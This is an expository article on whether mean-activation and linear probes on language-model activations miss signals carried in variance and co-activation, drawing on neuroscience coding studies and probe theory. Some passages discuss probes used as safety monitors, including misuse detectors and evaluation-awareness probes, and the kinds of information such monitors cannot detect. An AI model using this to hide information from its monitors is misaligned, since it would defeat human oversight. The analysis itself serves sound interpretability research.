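# Do mean-activation probes miss information carried in co-activation and variance?

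## Rate codes, combinatorial codes and what a probe averages

A neural code is a relation between a signal, such as the direction in which an object moves, and the activity of the neurons that respond to it. Neurons communicate mainly through brief electrical impulses called spikes, and physiologists have long described a neuron's activity by its average number of spikes per second. Researchers who study artificial neural networks also use averages. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and researchers often try to learn what the numbers represent by averaging them over one text, or over many texts of the same kind, and comparing the averages. This takes little compute and often works. But averaging discards how the numbers vary around the mean and which of them rise and fall together, and neuroscientists have found reasons to think that both can carry signals.

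### Three codes in a population of three neurons

A *unit* can be one neuron in a brain or one number in an artificial network's activations. In a *rate code*, the signal changes the average activity of units. The idea comes from an early experiment on nerve fibres from frog muscle, in which Adrian and Zotterman found that the frequency of spikes changed with the strength of stimulation (recounted in Brette, 2015, *Philosophy of the Spike*).

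In a *combinatorial code*, the signal changes which units are active and which are silent at the same time. Osborne, Palmer and colleagues (2008), in *Combinatorial coding in neural populations*, write each pattern of activity as a binary word. They divide time into 8-millisecond windows and, for each window, write 1 for every neuron that fires and 0 for every neuron that stays silent. In a *variance code*, the signal changes how much activity fluctuates but may leave the average the same.

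Suppose three neurons, A, B and C, respond to a bar that moves left or right. The word 110 means that A and B fire while C is silent.

| Code | Bar moves left | Bar moves right | Average per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | each neuron fires in 20% of windows | each neuron fires in 60% of windows | differs |
| Combinatorial, easy | always 110 | always 011 | differs for A and C |
| Combinatorial, hard | 110 or 001, equally often | 101 or 010, equally often | 0.5 either way |
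| Variance | each neuron fires exactly 2 spikes | each neuron fires 0 or 4 spikes, equally often and independently | 2 either way |

In the easy combinatorial code, the total number of spikes is always two, so it can't distinguish the directions, but neuron A can because it fires only for leftward motion. In the hard version, neither a single neuron nor the total is enough, because each neuron fires in half of the windows whichever way the bar moves, and the total is one or two equally often in both cases. The direction changes only which neurons fire together. A fires with B when the bar moves left and with C when it moves right. The *covariance* of A and B, which is the average product of their deviations from their own averages, is therefore +0.25 for left and −0.25 for right.

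The variance code needs spike counts over a longer window. A neuron that can only fire or stay silent cannot carry a pure variance code, because its average p fixes its variance at p(1 − p). With counts, the average is two for both directions, but the variance is 0 for left and 4 for right. Squaring the count's distance from two gives 0 for left and 4 for right, so an observer knows the direction after a single window.

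Researchers distinguish these codes in different ways. In *Optimal rate-variance coding due to firing threshold adaptation near criticality*, Girardi-Schappo, Maler and Longtin (2025) simulate a network in which weak inputs change the variance of the firing rate but not its mean, and they treat that variance as a measure of "pattern coding". This works because every neuron in their network connects to every other, so a pattern is defined only by the fraction of neurons that are active. In a population where the neurons differ, variance is no longer a reliable measure of the pattern, as the toy example shows.

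### Activation vectors and linear probes

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one *activation vector* per token, which is a list of usually thousands of numbers. Each position in the list is called a *unit*.

A *linear probe* predicts some property from a weighted sum of the values in such a vector, with one weight per unit. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to see what a network's middle layers contribute. By then, neuroscientists had been training decoders on brain recordings for more than a decade (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021, *Probing artificial neural networks*).

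A linear probe does not have to involve an average. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers injected one of nine sentences into a model's activations, then trained a logistic regression to identify the sentence from the single activation vector at the last token of the prompt. Logistic regression chooses the weights that make the predicted probabilities best fit the labels of all the training examples.

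The *difference-in-means probe* skips that fitting. Its weights are the average activation vector of one class, μ₊, minus the average of the other, μ₋, so w = μ₊ − μ₋. A new vector x gets the score w · x, and the usual threshold is halfway between the scores of the two averages. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses this probe to distinguish rhetorical questions from questions that ask for information. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses it to distinguish tests of the model from ordinary deployment, with a separate probe for each of the model's 80 layers.

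*Mean pooling* averages something else, namely the activation vectors of all the tokens in a text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use a mean-pooled linear probe as a baseline for detecting users who ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. For a text of n tokens with activation vectors x₁ to xₙ, the probe computes

score = (1/n) Σ (w · xⱼ) = w · [(1/n) Σ xⱼ].

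Because the probe is linear, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, so the two expressions are equal. The term *mean-activation probe* covers both probes that read a mean-pooled vector and probes whose direction is a difference in means.

Researchers keep probes this simple partly because simple probes need little computation. The model has already computed its activations, so a monitor only has to run the probe on them. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language model that does the same monitoring. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini, so what a probe misses has practical consequences.

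Ivanova and colleagues give the other reasons, which concern interpretation. A probe with enough freedom can memorise even random labels, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about the layer. Such a probe also can't distinguish one stage of processing from another, because any information present at a late stage was also present earlier. A strong enough decoder could name objects from the signals in the retina, though the retina does not recognise objects. Many neuroscientists add that a linear readout approximates what the next brain area could extract. Ivanova and colleagues accept this only as a rough proxy, because dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, often compute nonlinear functions, as do most of the steps from layer to layer in a language model. A linear probe may therefore underestimate how much information the system itself can extract.

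### Four averages

Four different operations go by the name of taking the mean, and arguments about probes easily slide from one to another.

Summing the word 110 over units gives two, and averaging gives two thirds. Both operations discard which neurons fired, so they lose both combinatorial codes in the table. Neuroscientists pool spikes in this way when they treat a group of neurons as interchangeable. Osborne and colleagues compared such pooled counts with full binary words for neurons in MT, a visual area that responds to motion, and found about twice as much information in the words. That result does not carry over directly to linear probes, because a linear probe on one full activation vector gives each unit its own weight before summing. With weights of +1 for A and −1 for C, it scores 110 as +1 and 011 as −1, so it reads the easy combinatorial code without error, but it cannot read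 the hard one. Evidence that patterns carry more information than counts is therefore only partial evidence that they carry more than a weighted sum can read.

Averaging over time or over tokens causes a different loss. In a brain, this averaging means counting spikes over a long window. The textbook Neuronal Dynamics, in its chapter *Variability of Spike Trains and Neural Codes*, questions whether animals often have time for this. A fly changes course within 30 to 40 milliseconds of a new stimulus, which leaves time for one or two spikes from a neuron. In a language model, mean pooling keeps a separate value for each unit but discards the order of the tokens and the record of which units were active at the same token. For example, a text whose two tokens have the activation vectors 110 and 001 has the pooled vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and so does a text with 101 and 010. A probe on the pooled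 vector therefore cannot recover the hard combinatorial code.

Mean pooling can also hide a signal that a linear probe would easily detect from a single token. If one token in a thousand raises the score by 10, the average rises by 0.01. Kramár and colleagues designed one of their alternatives to avoid this dilution by using the highest-scoring token instead of an average. Some of their probes pass each token through a small nonlinear network before averaging, which can preserve information that averaging first would lose. For example, the average of squared activations retains information about variance that the average of the activations does not.

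Sensory neuroscientists typically present the same stimulus many times, line up the responses and average them at each moment. This preserves each neuron's time course but removes differences between trials, including *noise correlations*, the tendency of two neurons to deviate from their averages on the same trials. *Neural population coding* (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, 2015) describes two views of these correlations that emerged in the 1990s. One is that they can form a separate channel of information if the stimulus changes them. The other is that they mainly limit the information a population can carry, because noise shared by many neurons does not cancel when averaged across them.

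An animal cannot average over trials. *Neuronal Dynamics* gives the example of a frog, which has to catch a fly on its current trajectory and cannot wait for the fly to repeat it. Osborne and colleagues conclude that a firing rate defined as an average over trials cannot be a symbol in the brain's code, because a symbol has to be observable in a single trial. The argument might also apply to variance codes, since a single trial has no variance either. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, answer that the brain has only a single noisy sample to work from with either kind of code, whether that sample is the response itself for a code in the mean or the set of squares and products of responses for a code in the covariance.

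Researchers build a difference-in-means probe by averaging activations over the examples in each class. This keeps the units distinct but discards the spread and covariance within each class. The information is lost when they choose the probe's direction, and the finished probe may still read a complete, unaveraged vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts this method with logistic regression, which learns from every training activation and so may find a better direction when the class averages do not mark the best place to separate the classes.

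For example, suppose unit A equals the signal plus a disturbance, and unit B equals the disturbance alone. B has the same average in both classes, so a difference-in-means probe gives it a weight of zero and leaves the disturbance in the score. A fitted linear probe can subtract B from A and recover the signal exactly.

Results from trained models are mixed. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares three linear probes that predict how Llama-3.1-8B resolves a conflict between instructions. At its best layer, the difference-in-means probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.81. Logistic regression reached 0.92, and a difference in means corrected for within-class covariance reached 0.97. Surface features of the prompts alone gave about 0.80, so the plain difference in means added almost nothing. But in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness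 to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, logistic regression and difference in means performed similarly for most writing styles. The one exception was a note-like style, where difference in means did better in all four models, by an average of 0.07 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fitted weights can depend on relations between units that do not hold when the style changes.

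The correction that raises the result from 0.81 to 0.97 uses a single covariance matrix, pooled over both classes, to find a better direction between two averages that already differ. The jump is therefore not evidence of a combinatorial or variance code. In the hard kind of code, the covariance changes with the signal but the averages do not, so no choice of weights makes the average scores differ.

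### What takes the place of a trial

When a cortical neuron receives the same stimulus twice, the number and timing of its spikes usually differ. Brette warns against calling all of this variation noise. Part of it follows the activity of neighbouring neurons, and a neuron in a tissue slice, isolated from the active network, responds to the same injected current with nearly the same spikes each time. Most neuroscience research on correlations and variance concerns variation that remains when the experimenter holds the stimulus fixed, whatever its origin.

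Language models normally have no equivalent. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the forward pass, which turns an input into activations and then into next-token probabilities, gives the same result whenever the server receives exactly the same requests. Users still get different answers to the same prompt, partly because the model usually picks each token by a random draw from its probabilities. Servers also process requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, which changes the order of additions in the computation and hence the rounding. These rounding differences reflect how busy the server was, so there is little reason to look for a code in them.

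Yang and colleagues draw a distinction that applies to both brains and networks. *Internal noise* is the variation that remains when everything about the stimulus is fixed. *Nuisance variation* arises when the property of interest is fixed but other properties of the stimulus change. They describe a model neuron that responds to edges near a preferred angle. Swapping the black and white sides of an edge changes the sign of the response. When both versions occur equally often, the average response is zero at every angle. The variance still depends on the angle, even without internal noise, because edges near the preferred angle produce large responses of either sign. Squaring the response recovers the angle.

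A deterministic network has essentially no internal noise, so it has no counterpart to noise correlation in the strict sense. Variance in a network can still mean three things. It can mean variation across the tokens of one text, which is measurable from a single input. It can mean variation across inputs that share a label, such as prompts that all contain a false statement but differ in topic and length. It can also mean variation across continuations sampled from the same prompt, where activations diverge once the sampled tokens differ, because each token becomes part of the input to the next step.

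Whether a network appears to use a variance code therefore depends partly on how researchers label the data. In the edge example, someone who knows which side is black can sort the responses into two groups, and within each group the average depends on the angle again. The same activations contain a variance code for angle and a rate code for angle and polarity together. When researchers find that a property of text is encoded in the variance, they should check for an unlabelled second property that flips the sign of the response.

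### Loss, recovery and use

Whether a mean-activation probe misses information is really several questions, and evidence on one does not settle the others.

Averaging loses information when two conditions differ in their full activations but have the same average. The three-neuron example above shows that this can happen, but not that it does in any trained model. Whether information is lost also depends on which average is used. For example, a pooled count loses the easy combinatorial code, but a difference-in-means probe reads it perfectly.

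It is harder to establish whether another readout recovers the lost information, and doing so requires experiments. Candidates include taking a maximum over tokens, or adding squares and products of pairs of activations to the probe's inputs. Such readouts can memorise the training data more easily, so only accuracy on new examples counts in their favour. Even an improvement on new examples may not come from signal in the covariance, because a richer probe can also improve by finding a better direction between two different averages.

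A probe can decode information that the system itself does not use. Brette points out that blood oxygen in the visual cortex varies with the orientation of a bar much as firing rates do, yet nobody concludes that the brain computes with blood oxygen. Osborne and colleagues say they do not know whether the cortex uses the extra information in spike patterns. For artificial networks, Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment in which probes decoded a property that was irrelevant to the task, because the researchers had inserted it at random into half of the inputs. Use is easier to test in these networks than in brains, because researchers can precisely erase or alter a pattern of activations and observe the effect on the output. A change in the output shows that the pattern matters somewhere downstream, but not which later layer uses it or how.

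## What a readout of means cannot detect

As the hard combinatorial code showed, a linear probe gives two classes the same average score when their average activations are equal. The probe might still separate the classes, because two sets of scores can have the same average and overlap very little. However, there is an exact result for probes trained in the usual way.

### The equal-means theorem

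Suppose a probe separates a positive class from a negative one by giving each activation vector x the score s = w · x + b. Logistic regression chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise the average *logistic loss*, which is log(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a positive example and log(1 + eˢ) for a negative one. The loss is near zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and it keeps growing as the score moves further in the wrong direction. Both curves are convex (they bend upwards), so by Jensen's inequality the average loss over several scores is never lower than the loss at their average.

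Now let both classes have the same average activation vector μ. Because the probe is linear, its average score is m = w · μ + b in both classes, and Jensen's inequality gives

average loss on positive examples ≥ log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

average loss on negative examples ≥ log(1 + eᵐ).

The right-hand sides are the losses of a predictor that ignores x and gives every example the score m. So for any probe weights, some constant score has a loss at least as low. If the classes are equally common, the best constant score gives each class a probability of one half, which has a loss of ln 2, so no linear probe can have a loss below about 0.69.

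*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves this for any number of classes and any convex loss, including squared error. The result is used in a method that erases a property from activations while changing them as little as possible. The paper also proves the converse, that if no linear predictor has a lower logistic loss than the best constant, the class averages must be equal.

The converse follows from the slope of the loss at w = 0. If a share p of the examples is positive, the loss falls fastest in the direction p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋), which is the direction of the difference-in-means probe, so a small step that way lowers the loss whenever the means differ. When the means are equal, logistic regression can't find a signal either, so using it instead of a difference-in-means probe doesn't help detect a purely combinatorial or variance code.

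The theorem is about loss and does not limit accuracy in the same way. Suppose a unit equals 1 in 99% of positive examples and −99 in the rest, while in negative examples it equals −1 in 99% of cases and 99 in the rest. Both means are zero, but a threshold at zero classifies 99% of examples correctly. Similarly, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that equal means do not force every linear score to an AUROC of 0.5, where AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. But a probe that minimises the logistic loss will not learn the useful threshold in the example above, because a constant score gives the lowest loss.

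Whether means are equal also depends on how researchers group the examples. He and colleagues used the erasure method to equalise the mean chest X-ray embeddings (activation vectors that summarise an image) of patients with and without a chest tube. Doctors insert such tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so the tube and the diagnosis are correlated. After erasure, a classifier given only the embeddings did worse at detecting the tube than a guess from the diagnosis alone, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

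A unit can respond to a feature even when its average activation is the same with and without that feature. Suppose three quarters of the patients with a tube have the disease, compared with one quarter of those without. A unit's activation rises by 0.5 if the patient has a tube and falls by 1 if the patient has the disease. Its average is −0.25 both with and without a tube, but among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube always raises the activation by 0.5. The model neuron that responded to edges of either polarity was a similar case.

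### Two units that agree or disagree

Suppose two units are each either 1 or −1. They have the same value in class A and opposite values in class B, and all four combinations are equally common.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Class | Product | Score x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | A | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | −1 | B | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | B | −1 | −1 |

Each unit averages zero in both classes, so the difference-in-means vector is zero. The product of the units is 1 throughout class A and −1 throughout class B, so a probe that multiplies them makes no errors.

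The last column is an ordinary linear score whose dividing line does not pass through the centre of the data. Its average is −1 in both classes, as the theorem requires, yet it classifies three of the four points correctly (75%) if a positive score means class A. Its logistic loss is about 1.00, compared with 0.69 for a constant, because the one wrong answer, at −3, is the most confident of the four. Researchers who report only the accuracy of a probe with a freely chosen threshold could therefore mistake a pure interaction between units for a weak rate code.

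### Units that differ only in spread

In the other example, every unit is independent and follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in class A and 2 in class B. Extreme values are therefore more common in class B, and a linear probe can exploit this. With one unit, the best threshold is about 1.36, and labelling everything above it class B gives 58% accuracy. This rule misses the large negative values of class B.

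Adding units does not raise the probe's accuracy above 58%. A weighted sum of independent bell-shaped variables is also bell-shaped, and here its standard deviation is always twice as large in class B as in class A. A probe on a thousand units therefore has to separate the same two overlapping curves as a probe on one.

A threshold on the square of one unit's activation, by contrast, catches large values of either sign and reaches 66% accuracy. With a threshold on the sum of squares, accuracy rises to about 85% for five units and 98% for twenty. For twenty units, the sum averages 20 in class A and 80 in class B, with standard deviations of about 6 and 25. Accuracy improves because the gap between the averages grows in proportion to the number of units, while the spreads grow only with its square root.

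With mean pooling, a probe's accuracy can depend on whether it squares values before or after averaging them. Suppose a text has twenty tokens and one unit carries this signal, with an independent value at each token. Averaging shrinks the spread by the same factor in both classes, so it is still twice as large in class B. Even a quadratic probe on the pooled value gets only 66% accuracy, the same as from one token. A probe that squares the value at each token before averaging gets 98%. Neighbouring tokens in real text are not independent, so the gain there would usually be smaller.

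### Linear and quadratic discriminants

Statisticians have a standard way to derive both kinds of readout. They model each class as a multivariate bell curve with its own mean and covariance matrix, and assign a new example to the class that makes it more probable. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities contains a constant, a weighted sum of the units, and the quadratic term

½ xᵀ(Σ_B⁻¹ − Σ_A⁻¹)x,

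where Σ_A and Σ_B are the covariance matrices of the classes.

*Linear discriminant analysis* assumes that the two covariance matrices are equal. The quadratic term then cancels, and the weights are Σ⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B), the covariance-corrected difference in means from *How Language Models Choose Sides*. If the means are equal, these weights are zero too. *Quadratic discriminant analysis* lets the matrices differ, so it keeps the quadratic term. In the spread example, that term reduces to a multiple of the sum of squares.

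*Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) uses a noisy version of the problem in which two units agree in one class and disagree in the other. Each unit has a variance of 0.3, and their covariance is 0.25 in one class and −0.25 in the other. Subtracting one class's inverse covariance matrix from the other's cancels the squared terms and leaves only the product of the two units, so the covariances alone determine that the quadratic rule multiplies the units.

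For activation vectors with 4,096 units, a linear probe has 4,096 weights and a constant. A full quadratic probe also has a weight for each of the 8,390,656 distinct squares and pairwise products, which gives it about two thousand times as many weights. Quadratic discriminant analysis also needs more than 4,096 examples in each class for the estimated covariance matrices to have inverses. With fewer examples, a quadratic probe may fail on new data even though the signal is present. A failed quadratic probe is therefore weaker evidence against a covariance code than a failed linear probe is against a rate code.

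Quadratic probes also miss some differences between classes. A quadratic probe is a linear probe whose inputs are the units, their squares and their products, so the equal-means theorem applies to those inputs. If two classes have the same means and covariances, no quadratic probe has a lower expected logistic loss than a constant. Fischer and colleagues built such a task, in which the classes differ only in statistics of third and higher order. A model restricted to means and covariances stayed at chance, while ordinary networks reached about 96%. Belrose and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which activations hold a property in encrypted form and no practical readout recovers it.

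### How a later layer turns variance into a mean

These examples concern a probe at one layer, but later computation can turn a difference in spread into a difference in means. Many networks apply a *ReLU*, or rectified linear unit, which replaces negative values with zero. For a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the average after a ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ. In the example of spread, the averages become 0.40 in class A and 0.80 in class B, so a difference-in-means probe applied after the ReLU can find a direction between them.

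Summing twenty such rectified units gives about 85% accuracy, compared with 98% for the sum of squares, because each ReLU discards the negative half of its input. If the layer also rectifies the negative of each unit, the two outputs add up to the unit's absolute value, and summing these absolute values again gives about 98%. So a probe that fails at one layer may succeed on the same information one step later.

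Co-activation needs a linear step before the ReLU. Suppose a layer computes the sum and the difference of the two units. In class A, where the units agree, the sum is 2 or −2 and the difference is 0. In class B, where they disagree, the sum is 0 and the difference is 2 or −2. This turns the difference in covariance into a difference in variance, so a ReLU on the sum averages 1 in class A and 0 in class B.

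Fischer and colleagues derive this process for networks in general. A layer's weights W change the covariance matrix from Σ to WΣWᵀ, which can move information from the covariances between units into the variances of single units. The nonlinearity then moves it into the means. For the simple nonlinearity z + αz², the average output of a unit is

mean + α × mean² + α × variance.

In their noisy example, the sum of the two units has a variance of 1.1 in one class and 0.1 in the other. With α = 0.5, the averages after the nonlinearity are 0.55 and 0.05.

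If a network needs a variance or a combination of units for its answer, it eventually has to turn that information into a form its output layer can read. Researchers who probe every layer would then find a difference in means somewhere. This is a serious objection to the idea that mean-activation probes miss much of what a network uses.

In practice, a nonlinearity does not automatically convert co-activation into a usable difference in means. Suppose a hidden unit adds the two informative units to a hundred others that have a variance of 1 and carry no signal. The standard deviation of its input is 10.2 when the two units agree and 10.0 when they disagree. After the ReLU, the means are about 4.07 and 3.99, a tiny difference compared with the standard deviation of about 5.9 within each class. A useful conversion needs weights that pick out the informative units, and training produces such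 weights only if they help with the task. Information that the network carries but does not use may therefore never become a difference in means, even though it might be useful for safety monitoring.

Normalisation also limits the process. Many language models rescale the activation vector to roughly the same length before each processing step. If every unit in a layer had twice the spread in class B, as in the example above, this rescaling would remove almost all of the difference before the next step could use it. It would not remove a difference in the spread of a few units relative to the others, or a difference in which units vary together.

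Trained networks also seem to rely on means when means are available. Fischer and colleagues trained networks in two ways on the noisy version of the two-unit task. In one, the training procedure received only the covariance of each class. In the other, it also received the identity of the cluster that each set of statistics described. Each class has two clusters, and every cluster has its own mean. Both versions solved the task, with different weights. When training continued on ordinary examples, the weights learned from cluster means barely changed, while those learned from covariances moved somewhat. This suggests that an ordinary network tends to recognise each cluster separately, even though the labels don't identify the clusters.

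Their results on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, show how well networks can learn from means and covariances alone. Networks trained on the real images reached about 94% accuracy. Networks trained on artificial images, drawn from Gaussian distributions with the same mean and covariance for each digit, did about 2.4 percentage points worse. The means and covariances therefore contained most of the information these small networks needed. However, the comparison does not separate the contribution of the covariances from that of the means, and the average image of a digit is already quite recognisable.

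### Does the architecture force features to be linear?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) go further than the conversion argument in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, arguing that the design of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, forces meaningful features to lie along fixed directions in activation space. If so, linear probes would work because of how transformers are built, and transformers could carry little information in variance or combinatorial codes.

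The theory makes four assumptions. First, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the *residual stream*. Second, attention moves content from one token to another through a linear map, and the *unembedding*, the matrix that turns activations into a score for every possible next token, is also linear. Third, the model uses the same weights at every position in the text. Fourth, the final token scores are a linear function of the last activation vector. Standard transformers roughly meet these assumptions.

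Saurez and colleagues then define a *communicable* feature as one that occurs in several contexts and whose value a linear interface can recover. They prove that the information relevant to such a feature lies in the same subspace in every context. Because the interface is linear, there is a vector w such that w · h gives the feature's value, or some function of it, for every activation vector h. If two contexts require the same output, their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w.

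By definition, a communicable feature must be linearly decodable, so the theorem describes only the features that a linear interface can read. It does not show that a network has no others. A feature stored as the agreement of two units is not communicable in this sense, so the theorem does not cover it.

The paper also gives an argument from capacity that depends less on the definition. A model has many more possible tokens than units, so it can't give each token its own perpendicular direction. It needs fewer directions if "dog" and "cat" share one for "mammal", and this sharing causes little interference if only a few features are active at a time. This is a good reason to expect many linear features close to the output. The argument is weaker for the middle of the network, where nonlinear components also read the residual stream. In each layer, a small network called a multilayer perceptron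 (MLP) applies a nonlinear function to weighted sums of the activations, so it can use variance and co-activation in the way described above. Attention also selects which tokens to read from by multiplying activations at one position with activations at another. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem may not hold for features that work through this kind of gating.

Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its linear output with an MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%, which is still well above the roughly 1% expected by chance. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, a structure that earlier work had found in models trained on such arithmetic, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. Saurez and colleagues conclude that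 a linear output is what forces representations to be linear. The experiment also shows that a transformer can keep most of the information it needs in a form that a linear probe misses, as long as the next component is nonlinear.

A linear probe can miss a property that is visible in the model's answers, even when the output layer is linear. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, show why with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane, where opposite quadrants share a label. The two units that agree or disagree have the same structure. Suppose four tokens have the scores 3(x₁ + x₂), 3(−x₁ + x₂), 3(−x₁ − x₂) and 3(x₁ − x₂). Each score is linear and averages zero in both classes. *Softmax*, the function that turns scores into probabilities, gives the token for the correct quadrant a probability of 99.5%. The most likely token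 therefore reveals whether the units agree, although no linear probe for agreement has a lower loss than a constant.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the same leak can't happen with only two output classes, under a simplifying assumption about the classifiers, but a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. In defence of the linear view, each quadrant in this example is linearly readable, so a researcher who looked for the four quadrants would find them. The probe fails because the researcher looked for a property that combines opposite quadrants. In a real model, however, the researcher doesn't know in advance which quadrants to look for.

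### Which probes do not depend on the choice of coordinates

If linear probes can miss a signal, researchers need a principled way to choose a richer probe. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) starts from the fact that the coordinates of an activation vector are partly arbitrary. Suppose two models give identical token scores for every input, and their final activation vectors have the same number of units and span all available dimensions. If both output matrices also have full rank, so that every direction affects the output, an invertible linear map must turn one model's final activations into the other's. If the output layer has a constant term, the map can also include a shift. Maps of the form x → Ax + b, where A is invertible, are called *affine* changes of coordinates.

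Lee and Kondor argue that a conclusion about what a representation contains should not depend on which of these equivalent coordinate systems the model happens to have. So if a family of probes can produce some score in one system, it should be able to produce the same score in any other. They also want the family to be simple, so that a successful probe reflects the activations and not the probe's ability to learn. They therefore require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions, in which every probe is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions.

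Their theorem is that only one kind of family other than the trivial one, which contains just the zero function, meets both requirements. It consists of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 gives full quadratic probes. The proof has four steps:

1. If the family contains a function, it also contains every shifted copy of it. The difference between a function and a slightly shifted copy, divided by the size of the shift, approaches the derivative, so the family contains all derivatives too.
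2. A finite-dimensional family with this property can contain only polynomials, exponentials such as e^(μx), where μ may be a complex number (which covers sines and cosines), and products of the two.
3. Stretching the coordinates by a factor t turns e^(μx) into e^(tμx). Unless μ is zero, different values of t give infinitely many independent functions, which can't fit into a finite-dimensional space. Only polynomials remain.
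4. Mixing coordinates then fills in the missing terms. For example, replacing x₁ with x₁ + tx₂ turns x₁² into x₁² + 2tx₁x₂ + t²x₂², and combining the results for several values of t isolates each term. Derivatives supply all the lower degrees.

The fourth step rules out probing only the 4,096 squares, because a change of coordinates turns some squares into products. Such a probe would read the example of spread and take little more compute than a linear probe, but it might work for one model and fail for an equivalent one. Lee and Kondor instead save weights by using a product of two weighted sums, (u · x)(v · x), which has 8,192 weights for 4,096 units. A linear change of coordinates turns any such quadratic probe into another of the same form, and lower-degree terms account for shifts. These probes don't form a linear space, because the sum of two products is generally not a single product.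 In Lee and Kondor's synthetic tests of whether two hidden values agree, a linear probe stayed at chance and a full quadratic probe made no errors.

The difference-in-means probe depends on how each unit is scaled. If someone multiplies one unit by ten, its difference in means and its weight both become ten times larger, so the unit contributes a hundred times as much to the score, although the information has not changed. Rescaling leaves the family of linear probes the same but changes which member this method chooses. Linear discriminant analysis avoids the problem because its covariance correction cancels the rescaling. Equal means stay equal under every affine change of coordinates, so no such change can help a linear probe in the cases that the equal-means theorem covers.

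The distinction between a combinatorial code and a variance code is less robust because it depends on the choice of coordinates. The product of two units' activations equals one quarter of their squared sum minus one quarter of their squared difference, so co-activation in one coordinate system appears as a change of variance in another. A full quadratic probe can detect both. In a brain, the coordinates are physical cells, so it makes sense to ask whether single neurons or combinations of neurons carry a signal, but in an artificial network the question is meaningful only where something fixes the coordinates.

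A ReLU largely fixes the coordinate axes, because it acts on each unit separately and rotating its inputs would change the computation. Lee and Kondor prove the affine symmetry only for the final layer, and they concede that inner layers may have different or only approximate symmetries, which could justify other families of probes. Researchers can also use their criterion to choose which probes to try after linear ones, but it doesn't imply that a second-degree probe is enough. For example, a property might depend on whether an even number of N units are negative, where each unit is 1 or −1 and all combinations are equally likely. Every polynomial of degree below N then has the same average in both classes, so detecting the property requires the product of all N units.

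## What recordings from brains show

Patterns of spikes often carry more information about a stimulus than pooled spike counts. Recordings from animals help show whether the extra information comes from differences between individual neurons, which a linear probe can use, or from changes in how neurons vary together, which it cannot.

### Words and counts in area MT

Osborne and colleagues analysed 36 neurons from visual area MT in three anaesthetised macaques. On each trial, a field of random dots stood still for 256 milliseconds, moved in one direction for 256 milliseconds, then stopped. There were typically 13 directions, all within 90 degrees of the neuron's preferred direction, and each appeared up to 222 times.

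The experimenters recorded the neurons separately, so Osborne and colleagues had to assemble the population afterwards. They first aligned the data so that all neurons had the same preferred direction. For each neuron they then drew a random trial with a given direction, and they combined the neurons' activity in the same 8-millisecond window into a binary word that such a population might have produced.

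The stimulus here is the combination of direction and time since the motion began. Entropy, −Σ P log₂ P, is high when many words are about equally likely. The information that the words carry about the stimulus is their entropy over the whole experiment minus their average entropy when direction and time are fixed. One bit is enough to halve the number of equally likely possibilities.

Words from 16 neurons carried more than one bit. The pooled spike count carried less than half as much information as the words, and stayed below one bit even with all 36 neurons. The short window matters because MT guides smooth pursuit, the eye movements that follow a moving target, and these movements rely on only about 25 milliseconds of visual motion.

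Osborne and colleagues simulated populations of ten independently firing neurons and removed different kinds of diversity to find the source of the gain.

| Time course of firing | Tuning to direction | Extra information in words |
|---|---|---|
| differs between neurons | same | as much as in the recorded neurons |
| same | differs between neurons | about half as much |
| same | same | none |

The extra information therefore came mainly from differences in the neurons' time courses. Some MT neurons respond to the start of motion with a brief burst and others with a slower rise, and the extra information was concentrated around this onset. In the second row, the neurons still differ in how strongly they respond, so knowing which one fired is still useful. In the third row, the neurons are interchangeable, so the count contains all the information.

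Most of the extra information came from words with few spikes, typically just one. In a group of nine neurons, a count of one spike was compatible with a wide range of directions and times, but each of the nine possible one-spike words was compatible with a much narrower range.

Silent neurons also added information. In one example, a spike from the first neuron carried 0.44 bits if the observer ignored the other eight neurons and 0.71 bits if the observer knew they were silent. In about 30% of one-spike words from ten neurons, the word carried significantly more information than its spike and its silences did separately, a property called *synergy*. With 16 neurons, the share rose above 60%.

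### Synergy does not require correlation

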